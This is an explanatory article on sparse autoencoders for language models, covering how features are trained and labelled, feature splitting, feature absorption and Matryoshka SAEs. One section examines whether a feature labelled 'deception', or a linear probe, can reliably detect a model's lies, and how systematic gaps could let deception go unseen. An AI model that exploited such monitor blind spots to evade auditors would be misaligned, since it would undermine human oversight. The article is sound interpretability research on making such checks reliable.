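# Feature splitting, absorption and seed dependence in sparse autoencoders, and what they mean for concept labels

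## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its features get names

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts from a large learned set. People, or other language models, then look at the text on which each part appears and give the part a name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "base64" (a way of writing binary data as text) or "deception". SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network produces its behaviour internally. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all trained large SAEs on their own models, partly in the hope that auditors will one day be able to use the named parts to check a model for dangerous tendencies. However, the parts an SAE learns depend on how it is trained. A part may split into narrower ones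 when the researcher chooses a larger set, and two training runs that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different sets.

### Activation vectors, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In a very small model, an activation vector there may have 512 entries, so each token corresponds to a point in 512-dimensional space.

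The single entries of the activation vector, or neurons, often make poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which can combine any mixture of neurons. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Under the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions, the length of the activation vector along a direction measures how strongly that concept is present, and two concepts present together add up. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that the hypothesis holds for some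 concepts but fails for others, which networks encode in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways.

A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these extra directions to store more properties than they have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect by training a tiny network to compress five properties into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each property was rarely present, the network stored additional ones at an angle to the first two. This causes interference, because an active property also looks like a slight activation of its neighbours, but properties that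 rarely occur together rarely interfere. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several unrelated meanings can arise without it.

If superposition occurs, reading an activation vector requires recovering many unknown directions from a smaller set of numbers. This is possible only if few of the directions are active at a time, and SAEs are designed on the assumption that this is the case.

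### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the two steps of an SAE as follows:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, with n numbers, and f(x) is a much longer list of M numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each row of W_enc is the encoder direction of one feature. The SAE takes the dot product of this direction with x and adds a bias to get a score, and the function σ sets most scores to zero. A feature whose score is still nonzero is active, or fires. Each column of W_dec is a decoder direction, the vector that an active feature adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its strength. The difference between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. A feature's encoder and decoder directions often start out the same, but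 in most SAEs they can diverge during training, so the direction a feature detects in x may differ from the one it adds to x̂.

The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and M is its width. A feature here means a learned unit of the SAE. It may or may not capture a represented property, which is something the model itself encodes and uses. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned units "latents" to keep the two distinct.

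Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which in the general form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give in *Jumping Ahead* is

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S on codes with too much activity, weighted by the coefficient λ. Lowering one term tends to raise the other, since a sum of more directions can match x more closely. Neither term depends on meaning or on what the model later does with the vector.

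Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones unchanged, together with an L1 penalty, the sum of all feature strengths. The L1 penalty makes features weaker than they should be. Suppose one feature, with a decoder direction of length 1, would rebuild x perfectly at strength a. If its actual strength is f and the penalty has weight λ, the loss is (a − f)² + λf. This is lowest at f = a − λ/2, which is less than a. ReLU also keeps weak positive scores on tokens where the property is missing.

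In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced both ReLU and the sparsity penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no penalty because k directly sets the sparsity (L0), the average number of active features. JumpReLU, proposed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives each feature its own learned threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero, scores above it pass unchanged, and the penalty counts active features regardless of their strength. With scores of 6, 0.8 and −1, ReLU keeps 6 and 0.8, while TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 keep only 6.

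The meaning of a zero activation depends on the activation function. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero when its score is below a threshold learned in training under a penalty on the number of active features. TopK may keep a score of 0.8 on one token and set the same score to zero on the next, only because k other scores there are higher.

### What the researcher chooses

Researchers choose all the settings of an SAE, because the model under study doesn't determine them. *Gemma Scope* offers more than 2,000 SAEs, with widths from about 16,000 to about a million features and several sparsities for each layer and width. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models come with small, medium and large targets for L0. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features,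 on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the largest, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

The researcher also picks the architecture (ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU or another), the layer, the training text, and the seed, a number that fixes the random starting weights. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens of the same kind of text used to train an earlier Gemma model. The text used to inspect an SAE later also affects which features fire. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), 15% of the features in one dictionary of 131,000 never fired on passages of 256 tokens, compared with 5% on passages of 1,024.

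Minimizing the loss does not identify the right settings. Gao and colleagues show this with the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token, which could give every activation vector its own direction. The reconstruction would be perfect and the code as sparse as possible, but the dictionary would reveal nothing about the model's structure. Lieberum and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of a good SAE.

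### From examples to a label

After training, a feature has a number but no label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, is number 31,164,353 in a dictionary of 34 million features. To find a label, researchers run the model and the SAE over a large body of text and rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with examples from the top 20. Human labelers read the top passages and look for what they have in common. The two raters in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) read the top 20 passages and random samples of weaker activations, and checked which next words the feature made more likely.

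Nobody can do this for millions of features, so language models write most labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a description of a feature from sample passages. A language model then predicted, from the description alone, how strongly the feature would fire on other text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For the first five features of one dictionary, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The label with the negative score, "actions performed by a subject or object", is worded as confidently as the others. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compares automated labels to a "variable name", which is apt because a variable's name is useful to programmers but does not determine what the variable holds.

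Strong activations make a feature's pattern easy to see, but they may not be typical. Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest all matched well, but the fit worsened as activation weakened, and weak activations included other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical essay, estimates that the label fits fewer than 10% of the occasions on which the feature fires, and that the text at the median activation has nothing to do with the bridge. The estimate was read by eye from a published graph, so the exact share is uncertain, but it agrees in direction with Anthropic's own grading. Large activations have the most effect on the model's output, so a name based on them may describe the feature's main influence and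 still misdescribe what usually activates it.

Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" received a high score because the scoring method gave too little weight to uses of "stop" on which the feature does not fire.

Newer procedures sample more evenly across a feature's activation range. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gave the labelling model 40 passages, four from each tenth of the range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top passages with five from each quarter. It also tests the label on hard cases, where the feature is inactive but another with a similar decoder direction fires. Wider sampling exposes mismatches between a label and its feature but doesn't necessarily fix them. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability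 without explanations* (2025), the most interpretable group of features remained interpretable across the whole range, while the others became markedly harder to interpret at weaker activations.

### Three claims behind the label "deception"

The 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet contains a feature labeled "Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others". In conversation, people shorten this label to "deception". An auditor who watches the feature while the model answers questions about its own conduct could use the shortened label to support any of three claims.

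One claim is that the model has the represented property, meaning that it encodes deception as something distinct and uses it. A label's ontological weight is the support it gives to this claim. Top-activating passages add little weight because they show only when the feature fires. Interventions add more. When Templeton and colleagues forced the bridge feature to ten times its maximum strength, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the direction clearly has an effect that fits its name. But the concept's boundaries in the model may still differ from those in the dictionary. A wider dictionary might replace the single deception feature with separate features for fraud, bluffing and white lies. Bricken and colleagues asked at the outset whether models are really composed of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and took no side.

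The auditor may instead claim that deception is present on this input because the feature fires. This claim requires specificity, meaning that the concept is present whenever the feature is active. It also depends on the kind of deception. A novel about a swindler, a user's question about fraud and a lie by the model itself all involve deception, but we can apply the label with any confidence only to the first two. Templeton and colleagues warn of the difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying".

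An auditor would most like to make the third claim, that deception is absent because the feature does not fire. This requires sensitivity, meaning that the feature fires whenever the concept is present, but a label can score well even when the feature is not sensitive. Suppose a feature fires on one lie in five and never on a true statement. Whenever it fires, the auditor can be certain of a lie. But if half of all statements are lies, its failure to fire lowers the probability of a lie only from 50% to 44%. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight real features with label scores above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero, measured on new passages that a language model wrote to fit the label. Flaws in the passages may explain the zero for three of the eight.

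An autoencoder trained with a different width, sparsity or seed might have had no such feature, or several. The auditor would therefore need to do further checks before treating the word "deception" as evidence for any of the three claims.

### Linear probes as a comparison

The usual yardstick is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activation vectors to detect one chosen concept. For deception, the researcher collects honest and deceptive examples, records the activation vector for each, and fits a direction w and a bias b so that

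p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

comes close to 1 on the deceptive examples and close to 0 on the honest ones. An SAE's encoder also takes the product of x with one direction per feature. The difference lies in how the direction comes about. The probe needs labelled examples and a concept chosen in advance, while the SAE needs neither and may turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for. Barez and colleagues accordingly recommend SAEs for exploration and regard probes as the more direct instrument once the concept is known.

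Probes tend to do better than SAEs at detection. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activation vectors with known properties and measures detection with the F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent properties, and the best SAE architecture scored about 0.88. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested deception detection in a real model, Gemma 2 27B, by comparing classifiers that read raw activation vectors with classifiers that read SAE features. The classifiers using SAE features had equal or slightly lower scores on most datasets, with some gains in one setting where signals related to safety overlap with those of deception. These classifiers could combine many features, so their scores are weak evidence of how well any single feature labeled "deception" detects it.

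A probe shows that information about a concept can be read from the activation vector, but this does not establish that the model uses it. A probe trained on staged lies may also detect the staging rather than the lying. Probes are most useful where they disagree with a feature. If a well-tested probe detects deception on an input where the "deception" feature does not fire, the information was in the activation vector, and the problem is in the dictionary or the label.

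## Feature splitting: one base64 feature becomes three

A feature may fail to fire on part of its concept because other features cover that part. Bricken and colleagues described the best-known case in 2023, after training dictionaries of increasing width on the same small model. They often found several more specific features in a wider dictionary where a narrower one had a single feature, and they called this feature splitting.

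### The base64 case

The model was a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, with one layer and 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the activity of these neurons, keeping the sparsity penalty fixed and raising the width from 512 features to 4,096 and then to 16,384. The 512-feature SAE had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-feature SAE had three, and the 16,384-feature SAE had many more.

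Of the three base64 features, one fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Before this was noticed, the three looked like a fault, because the most active one skipped some tokens in base64 strings and it was unclear why two others fired on base64 as well. The letter and digit features make roughly the same next tokens more likely, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to further digits. This is probably because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits such as "89" into one token, so a single-digit token never has another digit after it. The split therefore follows a difference that helps the model predict text.

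The third feature responded to base64 strings that encode ASCII text, meaning ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. This rule was not obvious, and nobody had thought to look for it beforehand. The first clue was that the feature responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Of the three features, only this one had top examples containing stretches that decode into readable characters.

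The 512-feature dictionary also has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The 16,384-feature dictionary has a version for machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Related features do the same for "quotient" and "subgroup" in abstract algebra, and for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" in physics. A still larger dictionary has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

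To trace these relations, Bricken and colleagues linked features from different dictionaries if the features had similar activations on the tokens where at least one of them fired. Some features in the wider dictionaries were linked to several features in a narrower one, so features had merged as well as split, and the links did not form a family tree. Each dictionary comes from its own training run, so "one feature becomes three" is a figure of speech.

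### Why a wider dictionary splits features

A small example shows why the training loss rewards splitting. Suppose that a concept has three sub-kinds and that the model's activation vector for sub-kind i is

x_i = √0.9 · u + √0.1 · v_i

The vectors u, v_1, v_2 and v_3 have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The sub-kinds share the direction u, and each has a small component along its own v_i. Every x_i has length 1, since 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means identical directions.

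A single feature along u recovers 90% of the squared length of each vector. Three features along x_1, x_2 and x_3 recover all of it, and still only one of them needs to fire on each input. The encoder can pick out the right feature using only the specific part, because v_1 has a positive dot product with x_1 and a dot product of zero with the other two. But the decoder directions consist mostly of the shared part, so split features lie close together. Bricken and colleagues also found that the base64 features in their dictionaries formed a tight cluster.

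Adding an L1 penalty with weight λ does not change the outcome. If a feature has cosine similarity s with the activation vector, its best strength is s − λ/2, and the loss on that input is

1 − (s − λ/2)²

As long as the feature fires, a larger s means a lower loss. The feature along u has s ≈ 0.95 and the split features have s = 1, so a wider autoencoder can lower its loss by splitting the general feature at any penalty that leaves that feature active.

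A dictionary with room for four features could instead keep u as a general feature and add v_1, v_2 and v_3 as modifiers. This also rebuilds every vector perfectly, but two features fire on each input, with a total strength of √0.9 + √0.1 ≈ 1.26 instead of 1. The split dictionary has a lower penalty whether the penalty counts active features or adds up their strengths. Because both dictionaries describe the same activation vectors, we cannot tell from a split whether the model has three similar properties or one general property with three modifiers.

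Splitting also competes with learning new concepts. Replacing the feature along u with three features takes two additional features and lowers the squared error by 0.1 on each input that contains the concept. Using those two features for unrelated properties of length 1 instead would lower it by 1 on each input that contains one of those properties. Ignoring the penalty, splitting reduces the total error more if the concept is more than 20 times as common as each property. So we should expect common concepts to split long before a dictionary has a feature for every rare one.

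### The conjecture of "true features"

Bricken and colleagues conjectured, more optimistically, that there is an idealized set of features that training would find if the dictionary could be as large as necessary. These "true features" come in groups with similar directions because they have similar effects. For example, several features for full stops in different contexts would all predict a space and a capital letter. A narrow dictionary provides a "summary" of the full set, using fewer and less specific features. If this is right, the choice of width matters much less than it seems to, and "base64" and "digits in base64" would both be correct labels at different levels of detail.

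Their main evidence that features are more than products of the method was universality, the tendency of similar features to appear in different models. They trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start and trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on it. They then matched each feature in the first model with the feature in the second whose activations correlated with it most over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons in the same way. The base64 feature for letters had a correlation of 0.85 with its match.

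Towards Monosemanticity concluded that the features are not just artifacts of dictionary learning, or that if they are, the artifacts are at least consistent. The second possibility matters for splitting because both dictionaries had the same width and training method, so any tendency of the loss to split base64 in three would affect both. The same group had earlier found a single base64 neuron, without using an SAE, in a model with a different activation function. That is better evidence for a general base64 property, but it supports only the broad label, not the division into letters, digits and encoded text.

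Bricken and colleagues also had doubts, mostly because of the many features for "the". A model could represent "the" and physics as two separate properties, and the SAE might join them only because training penalizes one active feature less than two. They suspected that the model does use joint properties to some extent. Separate properties would only add their effects on the next word, making both words that follow "the" and words common in physics more likely. A joint property allows a sharper prediction of the nouns that follow "the" in a physics text. They also considered that some properties might vary continuously, in which case there may be no correct number of features.

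### Detecting a split with a sparse probe

*Towards Monosemanticity* identified splits by comparing dictionaries of different widths. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for them within a single dictionary using k-sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to k of the dictionary's features. They chose these features by training a probe on all features with a penalty on large weights and keeping the k with the largest weights. They then trained an ordinary probe on those k features and recorded its F1 score. If going from k to k + 1 features raised the score by more than 0.03, they counted the added feature as part of a split.

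They tested this on the first letter of a token, a concept for which the right answer is always known. One *Gemma Scope* dictionary of about 16,000 features, trained on the earliest layer of Gemma 2 2B, has two features for the letter L, one that fires on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and one that fires on those beginning with an uppercase "L". The score for "starts with L" therefore jumps when the probe may use two features instead of one, while the score for N hardly changes. Splits were more common at lower L0 across the dictionaries they examined. We would expect this from the geometry above, since a dictionary that can use only a few features at a time has little room for a general feature alongside a specific one.

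Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.03 by judgement, after looking at clear cases with jumps of 0.05 to 0.1. The method also requires labelled examples of the general concept, so it cannot detect splitting in a concept nobody has named. A jump shows that several features share a concept, but it does not show that a narrower dictionary would have a single feature for it.

### What a split does to a label

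Chanin and colleagues consider the split of L "not necessarily problematic", because both features are easy to find and the finer distinction is needed for some purposes. An auditor who wants the general concept can treat it as present whenever either feature fires. This works only if the auditor has found all the parts, the parts together cover the concept, and none extends far beyond it. The three base64 features come close to meeting these conditions, since together they seem to cover the activations of the single feature in the narrower dictionary. The last condition is harder to meet where features merge as well as split, because a part linked to two broader features may also fire on inputs that belong only to the one the auditor isn't looking for.

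The label of each individual part does change. Suppose someone finds the letter feature first and calls it "base64". The label is still specific but no longer sensitive, since the feature mostly skips digits. A feature labeled "deception" that in fact covers only fraud would have the same kind of gap. (In feature absorption, a related problem, the missing cases follow no such tidy rule.)

Some splits leave no usable labels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes one that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the property that split was a position in the prompt with only two possible values. At least ten features shared this property. Each fired on a small set of prompts, and these sets overlapped little and had no apparent meaning.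 Shi and colleagues know of no study showing that these features play different roles in the model.

### The conjecture since 2023

Later work has mostly been evidence against the idea that an unlimited dictionary would contain the true features. Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that split features are combinations of true features. Suppose a model represents three properties, two that are common and often occur together and one that is rare. An SAE with three features may learn one for each common property alone and one for the pair, leaving none for the rare property. The combined feature reduces the sparsity penalty every time the pair occurs, which can outweigh the occasional error from missing the rare property. On this view, the feature for "the" in physics text is a combination of "the" and physics, and widening a dictionary can take it further from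 the true features.

Splitting can lower the combined loss even when the data has no finer structure. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues report, Makelov and colleagues drew points from two round random clouds in 100 dimensions, so there were only two things to find. A dictionary of 1,000 features that they built at random still had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight they tried up to about 7.

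In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asks whether the base64 case shows that networks lack hierarchies, since the wider dictionary has no general "base64" feature alongside "ASCII in base64". Dorrell proves that under an L1 penalty, an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that fires only when another one does. Such a dictionary therefore can't contain both a "labrador" feature and a "dog" feature that fires on all dogs, even if the model represents both. So the absence of a general feature from a wide dictionary is not evidence that the model lacks the general property.

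The same paper covers dictionaries of unlimited width. If two features at right angles fire with strengths 3 and 4, their total strength is 7, while a single feature pointing along the activation vector needs a strength of only 5. Given enough features, the loss is lowest when every distinct direction in the data has its own feature. This is essentially the useless dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about, and it contradicts the conjecture in its literal form. However, Dorrell's analysis concerns ideal solutions and leaves out the limits of a real encoder. Splitting can also stop early in this analysis if the data lie along a few directions. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 features on points that formed a cross, only four were ever active.

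Experiments on small networks also show that splitting can stop, depending partly on the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses. *Towards Monosemanticity* had no independent count of the model's properties, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used networks with 64 neurons and a task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. With a strong enough penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionaries grew. With a weak penalty, it kept rising at every width tested, and with a very strong one, the features disappeared.

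Continuous properties could prevent a plateau. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points around a circle. As the number of features grew, the SAEs covered the circle with shorter arcs, one per feature, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of features. None of these arcs is a natural unit. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real models.

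In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most favourable recent evidence for a fixed set of features. They found that some general features lost to splitting return in even wider dictionaries, and that the loss does not occur if the narrower dictionaries are allowed to use more features at once. If that holds widely, the true features would include general ones such as "base64" as well as their sub-kinds, and many splits would result from setting the sparsity limit too tight.

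## Feature absorption: a "starts with S" feature that skips the word "short"

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on the part of its concept where a more specific feature fires. The specific feature's decoder direction includes the general direction. Chanin and colleagues named this effect in *A is for Absorption* (NeurIPS 2025). Their main example is a feature that fires on most words that start with S but not on "short".

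### Features 6510 and 1085

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activation vector at the new word and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters. For each letter, they then took the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe and compared how well the two detected words starting with that letter. They tested *Gemma Scope* dictionaries at every layer, and none performed as well as the probes.

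The errors depended on sparsity. In dictionaries with a low L0, the letter features had high precision (most of their activations were correct) but low recall, also called sensitivity. At a high L0, the pattern reversed.

In one dictionary, trained on layer 3 with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 detects words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. In a prompt with several such words, it fired on all of them except "short". On "short", feature 1085 fired instead, which responds to variants of that word, such as "short" and "SHORT". The decoder direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of that of feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

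Chanin and colleagues ablated features one at a time to find out which one the model's answer depended on. They set a feature's activation to zero, left everything else unchanged (including the reconstruction error), and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other 25 letters. On "short", the effect was more than 6 for feature 1085 and well below 0.5 for every other feature.

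This result doesn't tell us which part of feature 1085 matters, because its direction also contains whatever else the model encodes about the word. So they repeated the ablation after removing the probe direction. If d is the decoder direction and s is the probe direction, scaled to length 1, what remains is

d′ = d − (d·s) s

Ablating this remainder had no significant effect. The model therefore uses the S direction when it spells "short", but in this dictionary the direction comes from a feature any labeller would call "short".

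In another experiment, they tried to make the model name the wrong letter by setting the correct letter's feature to zero and activating another letter's. The edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would help explain the failures, since setting feature 6510 to zero changes nothing on a word where it is already zero, but they did not trace the failures to absorption.

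### Why the training loss favours the gap

Let p be the direction for the parent property "starts with S" and c the direction for the child property "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. Since "short" always starts with S, c never occurs without p. The activation vector is p for other words starting with S and p + c for "short".

A dictionary with separate features for p and c needs both of them to reconstruct "short", each at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. If the second feature instead points along (p + c)/√2, it can reconstruct "short" by itself at strength √2 ≈ 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way. The L1 penalty is proportional to total strength, so absorption lowers it. Absorption also lowers a penalty on the number of active features, because it reduces that number from two to one. Under TopK, it frees one of the k places for another feature, which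 lowers the reconstruction error.

For this to work, the parent feature must not fire on "short". An encoder direction of p − c is enough, because its dot product is 1 with p and 0 with p + c. The decoder direction is still p, so someone who checks only the decoder direction of feature 6510 will find a clean match with the S probe, even though the feature doesn't fire on "short".

Absorption can also be partial. If the second feature takes over a share δ of the parent direction on "short", the total strength there is

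(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to √2 at δ = 1. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison to prove that any amount of absorption gives a lower L1 penalty than none. Training can therefore reach full absorption in small steps, each of which lowers the loss.

Suppose the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. After full absorption, the parent feature fires on only the remaining 20%. It is right every time it fires (100% precision) but misses a fifth of the parent's occurrences (80% recall). In return, the average total strength per input falls from 0.30 to about 0.27.

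Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". On this account, feature 6510 represents "starts with S, but isn't one of the words with its own feature". The categories are then mutually exclusive rather than hierarchical, so an optimal dictionary can contain them. Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of features in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used in training, none formed a hierarchy that an optimal dictionary couldn't contain, but some pairs did on French Wikipedia and on computer code. A feature's exceptions thus seem to be fitted to the dictionary's training text, and how the feature behaves on one kind of text is a poor guide to where its gaps will matter on another.

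### Toy models with known properties

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data. They used four properties, whose directions in a 50-dimensional space were all at right angles to one another. One property occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the properties occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them perfectly. They then made the second property occur only with the first, and changed nothing else. The SAE still learned the right decoder direction for the first property, but that feature stopped firing whenever the second property was present, and the second feature's decoder direction became a mixture of the two. The other two features were unaffected. The data contained no superposition and no language, so neither can be the cause of the gap.

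The experiment also varied the parent property's strength, since real properties vary in strength. The absorbing feature combines parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it can't match this variation, and the parent feature sometimes fires weakly as a correction. With both properties at strength 1, the parent feature fired at 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred alone. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the parent feature did not fire. An auditor who dismisses weak activations as noise would miss all of these cases.

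Absorption can occur even without a strict hierarchy. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent feature still fired at only 0.67 on inputs with both. Absorption also appeared with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features per token across a batch but lets the number vary between tokens.

### Measuring absorption in real dictionaries

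For language models, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. They first used k-sparse probes to find all the main features for a letter, so that an ordinary split, such as the one between uppercase and lowercase L, would not count as absorption. They then collected the tokens that the linear probe classified correctly but on which none of the main features fired, and estimated the effect of ablating each active feature there. A token counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The rate is

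absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens the probe classifies correctly

"A is for Absorption" reports that a range of thresholds would work about as well as the ones it uses. The measured absorption rate is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the parent direction. The metric also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. After that, the model has moved the information about the first letter from the word to the position where it gives its answer, so ablating a feature at the word has little effect.

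Chanin and colleagues applied the metric to *Gemma Scope* dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and to L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, two other small language models. They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. The effect of width makes sense because a wider dictionary has room for more features as specific as "short", each of which can absorb part of a general feature.

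Tuning the sparsity helps only partly, because no single setting is right for all the labels in a dictionary. The letter features had their best average F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and about 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also differed between letters, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available.

All of this evidence concerns spelling, where the hierarchy is unusually strict. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the benchmark to families of concepts. It also replaces the ablation with a criterion that takes less compute, under which the absorbing feature must supply at least 40% of the activation vector's component along the probe direction. Chanin and colleagues had suggested a similar change. It makes the metric usable at every layer but removes the direct evidence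 that the model's answer depends on the absorbing feature.

### Why a label suffers more than under splitting

The parts of an ordinary split usually have related labels, so an auditor can find and combine them. But the cases that feature 6510 misses are covered by features with labels such as "short", which an auditor searching for a spelling feature would be unlikely to include. Chanin and colleagues warn that, for this reason, describing a model's behaviour may take far more features than expected.

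The usual way of labelling features also hides the gap. The top-activating passages for feature 6510 contain many words starting with S, and a reader has no reason to notice that one common word is missing. Sampling weaker activations doesn't help, because under full absorption the feature's activation on "short" is exactly zero. Measuring precision doesn't help either, because absorption leaves it at 100% in the example above. Someone would find the gap only by testing the feature on inputs chosen because they contain the concept, and only if those inputs happened to include "short".

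The exceptions are also systematic, because a feature with an absorbed exception misses the same kind of case every time. A feature labeled "deception" could miss every instance of one familiar kind of lie, and an auditor who tested it on five such lies would learn no more than from one. If the feature instead missed 20% of lies at random, it would miss all five only about 0.03% of the time, and the auditor could make up for its low recall by checking more text.

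### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy comes from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is a series of dictionaries in which each contains all the smaller ones. Every dictionary in the series has to rebuild the activation vector by itself, and the loss adds up their errors:

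L(x) = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features only. In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent feature but not the child. If the parent fires on p + c, the squared error is 1, the squared length of c. If it doesn't fire, the squared error is 2. The parent's failure to fire on "short" now increases the error, because the smallest dictionary has no "short" feature to reconstruct p in its place.

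Bussmann and colleagues first illustrate absorption with a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features has one for female words, which fires on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature does not fire on "Lily", which has its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features has both a "Lily" feature and a female-names feature that still fires on "Lily".

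They then trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with five nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 features. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activation vectors slightly less well, explaining 70% of their variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

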